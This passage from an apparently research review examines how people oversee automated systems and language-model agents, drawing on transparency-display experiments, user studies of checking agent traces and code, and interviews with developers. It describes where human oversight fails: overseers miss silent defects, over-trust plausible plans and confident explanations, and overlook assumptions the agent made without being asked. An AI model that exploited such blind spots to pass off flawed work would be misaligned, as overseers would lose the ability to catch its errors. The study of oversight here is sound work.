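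For a designer, the spread of the effects matters as much as their average. If the average effect across all transparent displays were 0.3 standard deviations, and the true effects of individual displays followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 23% of the displays would make performance worse. A designer who knew only the average would have good reason to try a transparent display but would still need to test it.

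The most closely matched pooled studies come from the Australian laboratory. Tatasciore and colleagues combined their vehicle-task experiments up to 2025 and reported that the high-transparency display improved the accuracy of automation use, reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust. The gain in accuracy came from hits, not from correct rejections, a detail that is easy to miss in that summary.

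### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Professionals might use a transparent display differently from students. They know the work well enough to recognise an implausible reason or forecast, but they may need the display less. Van de Merwe and colleagues found only four studies that used what they call subject-matter experts. Two of those tested car drivers, and the other two tested airline pilots and nuclear operators.

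Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The first two studied controllers, protection systems, interlocks (which block unsafe combinations of settings) and other automation of individual plant components. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and additional screens let operators follow the controllers and programs in detail. The second experiment added spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

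With this added information, crews responded faster to minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations in the plant and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated the work as less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the questionnaire used for the awareness ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

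In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedure for starting up the whole plant from cold. The crew monitored it and stepped in when something interrupted it. The transparent displays were two extra screens that showed the current part of the sequence, the steps still to come, what the agent had already done, and any alerts. Without them, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's own readings.

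This time the additional information did not change the crews' situation awareness, workload, achievement of goals or ratings of their own performance. Operators with the extra screens detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less often.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. The explanation about screens is plausible but incomplete, because the earlier experiments also used some separate screens without the same harm. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the displays, so it cannot show which was responsible. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be careful about extending the transparency principle to agents.

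The third experiment is the closest of the three to supervising a software agent on a long task. The two screens were much like an agent's log, and the plant's readings were independent evidence of the result, like the browser panel in the pizza order. Even an accurate log can lead people to catch fewer errors if they read it instead of looking at the work.

The good results with component-level automation are still useful, because automation that acts out of sight can be dangerous. In some branches of engineering, a system is called "transparent" when it works so smoothly that its user doesn't notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, interpret the Boeing 737 MAX accidents in terms of this kind of transparency. Correspondence between the developers and the regulator showed that the developers had intended MCAS, an automatic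 flight-control function, to run invisibly in the background. Disclosing what such a function is doing seems more likely to help than adding another screen about an agent whose work people can already see.

An earlier meta-analysis supported the "lumberjack" model, which holds that the more a system automates, the better people perform in routine conditions and the worse they perform when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model's predictions with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find these trade-offs, as they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Pooled results from simpler tasks may therefore not predict what happens in a control room, whether they favour a design or count against it.

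### Airline pilots and ship's navigators

In the study with airline pilots, one of the 17 in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, the pilots acted as ground operators who helped divert aircraft when their destination was unavailable. An automated planner recommended diversions, and the pilots had to judge whether each was valid. They verified the proposed plans less when the planner was more transparent.

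Pilots who check less are more efficient if the display already contains what they would have looked up, but they lose a chance to discover the error if the planner's information is wrong. Researchers could distinguish these cases by counting how often pilots correctly reject a plan, but not by counting how often they verify one.

Van de Merwe later studied how people might supervise the collision-avoidance systems of ships that may one day sail without navigators on board. His doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the team decided what such a system should disclose. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information people use to avoid collisions, then developed displays in workshops with five navigators. This is a more direct way to design a useful display than starting from the levels of a general model.

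The resulting design had layers for what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do. The perception layer could help a supervisor notice an omission. Van de Merwe and colleagues had suggested, for example, that a ship's system could draw boxes around the objects it has detected. If a navigator sees a fishing boat on the camera image with no box around it, the system has probably missed it, and the navigator can notice this even if the system can't detect its own error.

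In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested four versions of the display with 34 navigators. The versions differed in how much they showed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally made the system harder to understand, but with enough transparency the navigators understood its reasoning as well as they did in simple traffic. They took longer to understand its decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short. A supervisor who understands a bad manoeuvre only after the ship has begun to turn may have fewer ways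 to correct it.

Professionals showed some of the same benefits as students. The navigators understood more without reporting more work, and the nuclear crews worked better with component-level automation. But the professionals did not clearly show the increase in correct rejections that students showed in the IMPACT experiments. The navigators were interpreting the system's output, so their results concern comprehension. The faults that the nuclear crews detected were deviations in the plant rather than wrong recommendations, and the crews detected fewer of them in the experiment with an agent.

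### What pooling can and cannot settle

Pooling studies is a good way to test whether transparent displays usually increase workload, because many studies measured it and the average might reveal an effect too small for any single study to detect. Pooling helps a designer much less in deciding what to disclose, because each study used the word "transparency" for a different display. For the nuclear crews it included spoken messages about failed equipment, for the navigators it included the system's inputs, and for the students in the Australian experiments it meant the working behind a calculation.

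Using the SAT model as a common standard has not solved this problem. Skraaning and colleagues found that displays based on the model differed from one another, even when they came from the laboratory that proposed it, and that information supposedly belonging to one level sometimes appeared at another within a single design. Skraaning and colleagues considered it premature to treat the model as validated. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that all 17 studies in their review added information cumulatively, so averaging the results would not separate the effects of reasons, forecasts and uncertainty either.

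Overall accuracy also depends on how often the experimenter makes the system fail. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, adding uncertainty raised hits by 2 percentage points and correct rejections by 14. The table compares that display with a hypothetical one that raises hits by 6 points and lowers correct rejections by 6, assuming people respond the same way however often the advice is wrong.

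| Share of advice that is wrong | Gain in overall accuracy: uncertainty display | Gain in overall accuracy: invented display |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 37.5% | 6.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 2% | 2.2 points | 5.8 points |

When fewer than one in six recommendations is wrong, the invented display produces the larger gain in accuracy, even though it makes people miss more errors. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy would therefore mix each display's effect on people with the error rate each experimenter chose for the aid. Averaging hits and correct rejections separately would avoid this, but only a few studies report the figures needed.

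Even separate averages would come from people who encountered errors far more often than most overseers would. Pooling cannot show what these people would do if errors were rare, because none of the vehicle-management experiments tested that.

Testing whether people catch rare errors requires either many trials per person or many participants. If an aid is wrong once in 50 missions, a participant would need about 1,000 missions to encounter 20 errors, and at 12 seconds per mission, the decisions alone would take more than three hours. An experimenter could instead plant a single error in a long session and count how many people catch it. But to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% of people to 70%, the experiment would need about 93 people with each display. Recruiting 186 students is feasible, but finding that many licensed control-room operators would be much harder.

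## User studies with language-model agents

The simulated aids in the older experiments recommended one of a few plans, and participants could read the whole display in seconds. A language-model agent may take dozens of steps on websites or in files. It gives its overseer a trace, a record of its plan, steps, explanations and evidence, and reading the trace can take longer than doing the task. Five papers from 2026 describe small experiments, with 12 to 48 participants each, on how people check this kind of work. Only some of the experiments counted the errors people caught.

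### Checking a web agent's answers

The pizza order described earlier comes from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants in the first study ran the agent, Magentic-UI, themselves and could correct it at any time, but one pizza order still failed, and the final result was wrong in 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium prices. The scoring was lenient, since the agent's default choices counted as right unless the participant had asked for something else.

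Nine participants found the trace wordy or repetitive. For the second study, the researchers therefore designed three shorter displays.

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links from key phrases to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

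Participants used these displays to judge finished answers to questions, and could open the original trace whenever they wanted.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 s |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 s |

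People recognised most of the right answers with every display, so the displays differed mainly in how well people judged the wrong ones. This difference is weak evidence that the specification is better. Each display came with its own three tasks, two answered wrongly and one rightly, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to spot. The numbers are also small. Even if every judgement were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification. After the study had begun, the researchers also decided to count "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for some tasks.

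Participants spent the longest on wrong answers when they had the specification. They also returned to the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some complained that the specification's list was disconnected from the sequence of the agent's actions. That inconvenience may have helped by leading them to check the trace.

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the trace, so that clicking on a requirement or assumption showed the relevant passage and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They judged four with this display and four with the original trace. The researchers balanced the tasks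 across the two displays, which removed the main weakness of the second study.

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a very small difference (g = 0.18, an effect size corrected for small samples). With the new display, people who found an error did so faster (g = −0.65), but people who missed one were more confident in their wrong judgement (g = 0.85). The paper does not give the counts in the first two rows below, but its percentages and average ratings imply them.

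| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The whole gain in accuracy came from people accepting two more right answers. They rejected as many wrong answers as before, the same pattern as in the Australian experiments that added an aid's working to the display. With so few judgements, however, the study could easily have missed a real change in correct rejections of 20 percentage points in either direction. The evidence that people found errors faster is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for that effect includes zero.

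The change in confidence may matter more than the speed. With the original trace, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. An overseer could use that doubt to decide which answers to recheck. With the new display, the difference disappeared, so people could no longer use their doubts to find their mistakes.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made performance with the two displays more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so ordinary users would depend more on what the display shows.

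### Why a sensible-looking process misleads

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, because an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one part of it wrongly. In most of the failed attempts at the tuna task, the agent could see the heading of the appetiser section but did not scroll down to the recipes under it. Flowcharts of such a run and of a correct run might both read "open the site, find the appetisers, list those with tuna".

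Even a good plan is more likely to fail when it has more steps. If an agent carries out each step correctly 97% of the time, and every step has to be right, a sound 20-step plan will succeed only about 54% of the time (0.97^20).

A feature of the trace is evidence that the work is correct only if that feature is more common in correct work than in wrong work. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and it had a sensible plan for 95% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An overseer who sees a sensible plan should raise their estimate of the chance that the answer is correct from 50% to only about 53%. A senseless plan would be much more informative, because it should lower that estimate to 25%.

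An overview of the agent's process is good for spotting missing steps but bad for spotting careless ones, because it leaves out the details of how the agent performed each step. Seeing the process could therefore help some participants while misleading others. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required.

Visible evidence reassured people in a similar way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of, even though some of that evidence was inadequate. In the third study, nine of the twelve participants checked calculations, where it was clear whether the agent was right, but participants often missed errors elsewhere in the process. An agent can, for example, add up prices correctly after copying one from the wrong page.

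The ticks in the specification could also be wrong. The researchers wrote these displays by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly said that the agent had met a requirement, the display ticked it. This is realistic, since software that summarises a trace may well repeat its errors. People could therefore use the list to see which requirements to check, but could not rely on the ticks to know whether the agent had met them.

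*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a diagram of the process. The tool it presents, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a completed task into an editable graph, in which boxes stand for operations, tools or files and lines show how data passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed tasks that contained errors, some in the original prompt and others in the agent's actions. They understood the work better and detected more errors with the graph than with the prompt-based interface alone.

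This need not conflict with the flowchart's poor result, because the two studies compared their diagrams with different things. Participants in the Magentic-UI study could open the full trace whether they had the flowchart or one of the other two summaries. The Trace2Flow study compared having a graph with not having one, and some of the errors in it were difficult or impossible to recognise from the final output alone. A diagram can be better than the final output alone and still be less useful than a list of requirements.

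Wu and colleagues also found that people validated the work successfully mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. This fits the earlier account of how projections can expose errors. The graph shows an overseer which sources should agree. For example, if it shows that the agent read all twelve invoices in a folder, the overseer can compare that with the folder and with the total in the report.

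### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can often test an agent's work directly, but they have to think of the right test. *Looks Fine to Me* shows how often they fail to do so. Each of its 36 participants could write basic Python and completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic test fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but did not make the test fail. The instructions warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

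Participants readily identified the visible failures, which were much easier to deal with because people could not hand in their work until the test passed. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

In one task, the agent had to work out how much a member owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the error, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

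The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, one through generic checks and the other by reading the code. The largest drop between stages is near the top of the table. People nearly always did some extra checking, but it was often generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases they had evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

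Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

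Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the average rating out of five was almost one point higher for the defect they fixed. Asking overseers how carefully they checked might therefore be more informative than asking how sure they are, provided the interface compares each person's answer with their usual answers.

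Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that spending more time improves checking, because repairing a defect also takes time. When they dealt with the defect, participants also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Counting an overseer's clicks and keystrokes could therefore be a misleading measure of how well they oversee the agent.

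Halfway through the experiment, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result still suggests that overseers can learn what to look for if someone tells them what they missed. In ordinary use, they may not find out until a hidden defect causes trouble.

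A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced a correct piece of work in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a single success from the agent may be enough to undo that caution.

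All participants in *Looks Fine to Me* used the same interface, so the experiment does not show whether any kind of disclosure would have helped, but it does show what information was missing. "All tests passed" was true of the billing code but left out that no test included a refund. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that future systems could explain what a passed test establishes and highlight the requirements that no test covers. This would be similar to the statements of uncertainty in the IMPACT experiments, which gave people a specific question to look into.

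### Decisions that nobody asked the agent to make

An agent's result can satisfy a request and still be wrong for the user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the price against the website, approves the purchase, and finds an unexpected surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for residents, so checking it more carefully would not have helped.

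Users of Magentic-UI had the same kind of problem in real life. The agent assumed that the aquarium visitors were not Washington residents, and only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For a children's museum whose website lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that visitors were residents. The aquarium's website has a box that residents must tick, which may be why the agent made the opposite choice there. An overseer who had learned the agent's habits from one website would have predicted the wrong assumption on the other.

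Magentic-UI let participants approve and edit the agent's plan before it began. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 study of language-model agents by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, as finding that involving users in planning does not produce appropriate trust. Part of the difficulty with settling assumptions in advance is that many arise at points nobody can foresee when the plan is written. For example, the step "Look up the ticket price" gives no sign that the website will ask where the visitors live.

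The agent could also stop and ask. Several participants liked its questions and wanted more of them, preferably all at once. But asking about every small choice would burden users and interrupt those who want to leave the agent to work. The remaining option is to let the agent choose and then disclose the choice.

The specification in the Magentic-UI studies listed assumptions, for example that a family buying museum membership did not want guest passes. Participants praised the lists, and in the second study two people used them to find errors. In the third, three people disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own. They could not get credit for this because each answer was scored against a fixed solution. An experiment with tasks based on participants' own needs would be a fairer test of whether disclosing assumptions helps.

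A list of assumptions can also give people false reassurance. One participant in the third study judged an answer right partly because the assumptions made sense. Two others worried that the display had left something out when they saw a short list or none. They were right to be cautious, since a blank list could mean either that the agent had made no assumptions or that nobody had identified them.

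*Agentic Path Maps* also shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The researchers tested this with 48 novice data analysts. Each considered two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Analysts can answer such a question in many defensible ways, because they must choose which cases to exclude, which other factors to take into account and which statistical method to use. For both questions, the nine analyses in the experiment gave results ranging from positive to negative.

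For one question, participants saw a single analysis, and the researchers always chose the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, the middle and the highest) or all nine, in a chart that marked which choices led to which result. Participants stated their belief before and after, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved towards an extreme result:

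weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and ends at 8 has a weight of advice of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

People deferred less to the extreme results when they saw several analyses, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. When the researchers asked what they would try next, they seldom proposed analysis choices of their own and mostly stayed with the decisions the AI had shown them. The study is probably the strongest evidence so far that disclosing unasked decisions can reduce overreliance on an agent.

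Participants found the material harder and the display more demanding when it contained several analyses, although they also reported slightly more of the useful effort that goes into understanding. Going from three analyses to nine brought little further benefit, and participants reported slightly more of this useful effort with three, so showing three well-chosen alternatives may be enough.

The result is a limited measure of error detection because there was no single right answer and all the analyses were defensible, so there was no error to catch. The researchers also showed the most extreme result whenever they showed only one, which made deference as misleading as possible. An agent that produced a typical result would do less harm to people who relied on it. But an agent that selected its own three alternatives might choose three that agree, which would make a weak conclusion look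 well supported.

### Disclosing decisions while the agent works

Showing alternatives afterwards is too late if the agent has already acted, for example by buying tickets. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people can do while they wait for an agent, often for between 15 seconds and a few minutes. They first interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who regularly use agents. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and this sometimes worked. One saw that the agent was "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But most found the trace hard to follow, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, which could keep them longer than they intended.

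The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the main conversation with the agent. A second language model reads the agent's trace and work in progress, then posts short notes in the panel. It writes some notes about decisions the agent has made without instructions, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and others about ideas the user might want to explore. Users can open a note, ask about it or ignore it, and nothing they do in the panel changes the agent's work until they send the agent an instruction.

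Sixteen people each did two open-ended tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos, and the other half built small web applications.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
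| Considering alternatives they would not have thought of (median, 1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in, and another stopped the run because of a note about a departure from the prompt. Without Sidecar, the game's designer had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen. Noticing a decision this early can save the rest of the run, and could prevent harm in a task with lasting effects.

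The researchers did not plant errors or count how many errors participants caught, so these reports show that Sidecar can help but not how often. A participant who felt more involved may still have overlooked serious mistakes. Many said that they paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main window. Similarly, the nuclear crews detected fewer deviations in the plant when they had extra screens about the agent. Focusing on the panel would be dangerous if the second model left out an important decision. The study also tested Sidecar as a whole, so some of the benefit may have come from the chat rather than the notes about decisions.

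The higher mental demand came partly from notes that readers could not use. A designer with no programming background was happy to leave the algorithm to the agent, but she got notes about it when she wanted to know where the spacing and font had come from. Others found it tiring when suggestions ran several steps ahead of the work or came in quick succession. Which of the agent's own decisions are worth disclosing depends on whether the overseer has an opinion about them or would suffer from a bad choice.

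### No test of a forecast

Participants in the five papers' experiments saw plans, reasons, evidence, requirements, assumptions and alternatives. None saw an agent predict the results of its work with a probability or range. The experiments therefore can't show whether such forecasts help people catch a language-model agent's errors.

The yellow question marks in the Magentic-UI display came closest to showing input uncertainty. They showed where the agent had not established whether its answer met a requirement, which is more useful than a tick that hides the gap. One participant in the second study preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries seemed unjustifiably confident. But the question marks describe the agent's current knowledge and don't forecast what will happen later. The third study also changed so many parts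 of the display at once that it can't isolate their effect.

The alternatives in *Agentic Path Maps* show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. Their range does not measure probability, although it can look like a forecast. If three analyses give −2, 1 and 5, it does not follow that 5 is as likely as 1, or that the truth probably lies between −2 and 5, since all three analyses could share the same faulty data. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that summaries of many analyses can confuse what is possible with what is probable.

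Participants wanted to know how long they would have to wait, so Pu and colleagues had a language model forecast this from the prompt and the agent's early activity. The forecasts were not accurate enough and tended to be too long, and the final version of Sidecar used the elapsed time instead. The researchers suspect that waits are hard to predict because agents branch off and backtrack as they work.

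In most of these experiments, people judged finished work. At that point, an agent can no longer forecast whether it will find the right price, but it can state how confident it is that it found it. These displays didn't include such statements either. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study wanted a confidence level and said of the display, which had only green ticks, "It just seems like it's 100% confident".

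## Interviews and observation of people who oversee agents at work

In these experiments, researchers chose the tasks and displays that people judged. At work, overseers decide which parts of an agent's record to read and for how long. Researchers have interviewed overseers about these habits, and one developer has published usage data from its own product. This evidence can show what overseers want to know, what they look at and how demanding they find the work, but not whether a display helps them catch a larger share of errors, because nobody knows how many they missed.

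### How developers check coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who use agents to develop software. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the participants, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so participants were describing agents that are now more than a year old. The researchers asked what participants did before, during and after an agent's run, but did not watch them work.

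Much of the oversight happened before the agent started work. Some participants wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent, questioned it, and split the task into pieces they could test separately. One participant had learned not to leave technical choices to the agent, because it would make an important decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later.

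Participants in the Microsoft study rarely watched the agent work, whereas ten of twelve regular users interviewed by Pu and colleagues often did. The length of the tasks may explain the difference. On production software, the Microsoft participants mostly delegated small tasks that took the agent a minute or less, so they could wait for the result. Their habits may be a poor guide to how people oversee agents that run for hours.

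When they did notice trouble during a run, they often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. Noticing early did not always save much work. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Participants talked most about reviewing finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used to avoid checking everything.

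| What the developer relies on | What the developer concludes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | The agent did what the plan describes | The agent carried out a step badly or left it out |
| Test results | The code is correct | No test covers the requirement that the code breaks |
| A quick look at summaries, files or function names | Nothing important is missing or out of place | The mistake is inside a function that looks right from outside |
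| The agent's apparent knowledge of an unfamiliar subject | The agent's approach is probably sound | The developer would not recognise an error |

How much participants checked depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Even reading every line may not be enough when the reviewer is new to the language. One developer used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

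Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the second agent is also wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 12% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right only about 86% of the time (0.72 / 0.84), which is not much better than the 80% for one agent.

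The agents' explanations were of limited use. One developer said that an agent was wrong about its reasons about 10% of the time but still sounded confident. Another checked whether the agent's changes matched its stated reasoning, and was satisfied when they did. This check can catch an agent that says one thing and does another, but not one that has misunderstood the task.

The agents or their suppliers also did not tell participants some things, such as what happened to customer data once it reached another company's model. Some of the participants' difficulties would remain even with full disclosure. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because she had not written the code and did not understand it well. Participants also felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

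Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This is plausible, since nobody can inspect everything a fast agent produces. But whether a shortcut is worth using depends on how much time it saves and how many errors it lets through, and interviews can't establish the number of errors. The researchers also inferred the assumptions behind the shortcuts, but someone who relies on test results may know that the tests are incomplete.

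### Choices that researchers could not reconstruct

Long runs make it harder to find out what an agent decided. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for a few minutes to more than 19 hours. The interviewees typically needed between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of the results. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why.

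Some of the silent choices concerned the direction of the research. One participant saw an agent discard promising hypotheses for no visible reason. Others were small details with large effects. One participant discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another knew the subject well enough to find a result suspicious, and only because of that noticed that a single faulty condition in the code had invalidated the whole experiment. A third had confirmed that the agent followed the intended plan, but later found an error in how it had carried the plan out.

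In these examples, overseers could easily check the sample size if the agent listed it, but an agent can't list a fault in its code that it doesn't know about. The examples include only errors that people eventually found, so the interviews would miss any that went unnoticed, perhaps because the results looked plausible.

Every participant delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. When the agent set out options with reasons, one participant followed its top recommendation about 80% of the time. That could be good judgement or excessive trust, depending on how often the recommendations were right.

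Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that displays an agent's run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Users can open a branch to read the recorded reason for that decision, or trace a finding back to the step that produced it. They can also arrange the papers, hypotheses and experiments from the run in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of how they relate.

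Fourteen researchers tested Atlas on runs that addressed their own research questions. Each reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat panel and document viewer, in varying order. On average, a run lasted 84 minutes and produced about 170 items. Participants had 20 minutes to review each run, or about seven seconds per item, so they had to choose what to look at.

| Median rating | Chat panel and viewer | Atlas |
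|---|---|---|
| Understanding the agent's decisions (higher is better) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of what the run produced (higher is better) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 (lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

The record in the chat panel also included the directions the agent had postponed or ruled out, but participants had trouble finding them among everything else. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions. This suggests that arranging a record around decisions can make it easier to use without adding information. Three participants found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary interface, mostly because they were still learning to use Atlas.

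However, the study measured what participants felt they understood, not whether they were right. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show Atlas makes checking more accurate. Participants could probably tell which interface the researchers had built, and may have rated it more generously as a result. The largest improvement was in how confident they felt about what to do next. In the third Magentic-UI study, a clearer display also made people more confident, but the added confidence was in wrong answers, and they caught no more errors.

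Six of the participants then used Atlas for about a week, and one of them used the tree to correct a mistake. A summary in the chat suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This single case shows that the tree can reveal an error that isn't apparent from a summary, but not how often it does.

The tree would probably be less helpful for a detail like the sample of 20. Its branches show the options the agent recorded, so someone might have to open the code to find a number like that. Two people who used Atlas that week also looked for the agent's reasons for choosing one branch over another and found only the sequence of steps.

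### Showing enough without showing too much

When several agents work together, their record also contains the messages they send each other. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five worked in areas such as design or product management.

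The participants wanted different kinds of information.

- To find the source of a fault, some wanted to know what each agent knew when it made a decision, what information it had fetched, why it had chosen a particular tool, and in what order the agents had interacted.
- For ordinary users, one recommended a simple explanation of how the system works, with its strengths and weaknesses.
- Others wanted systems to state plainly what they could not do.

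One participant complained that agents "talk a lot", which made it hard to keep track of what was going on, and wanted to be able to jump to particular points in the record. More broadly, Naik and colleagues write that the detail developers need may overwhelm users, while a summary that suits users may leave out what an auditor needs. They propose tailoring the information to its audience.

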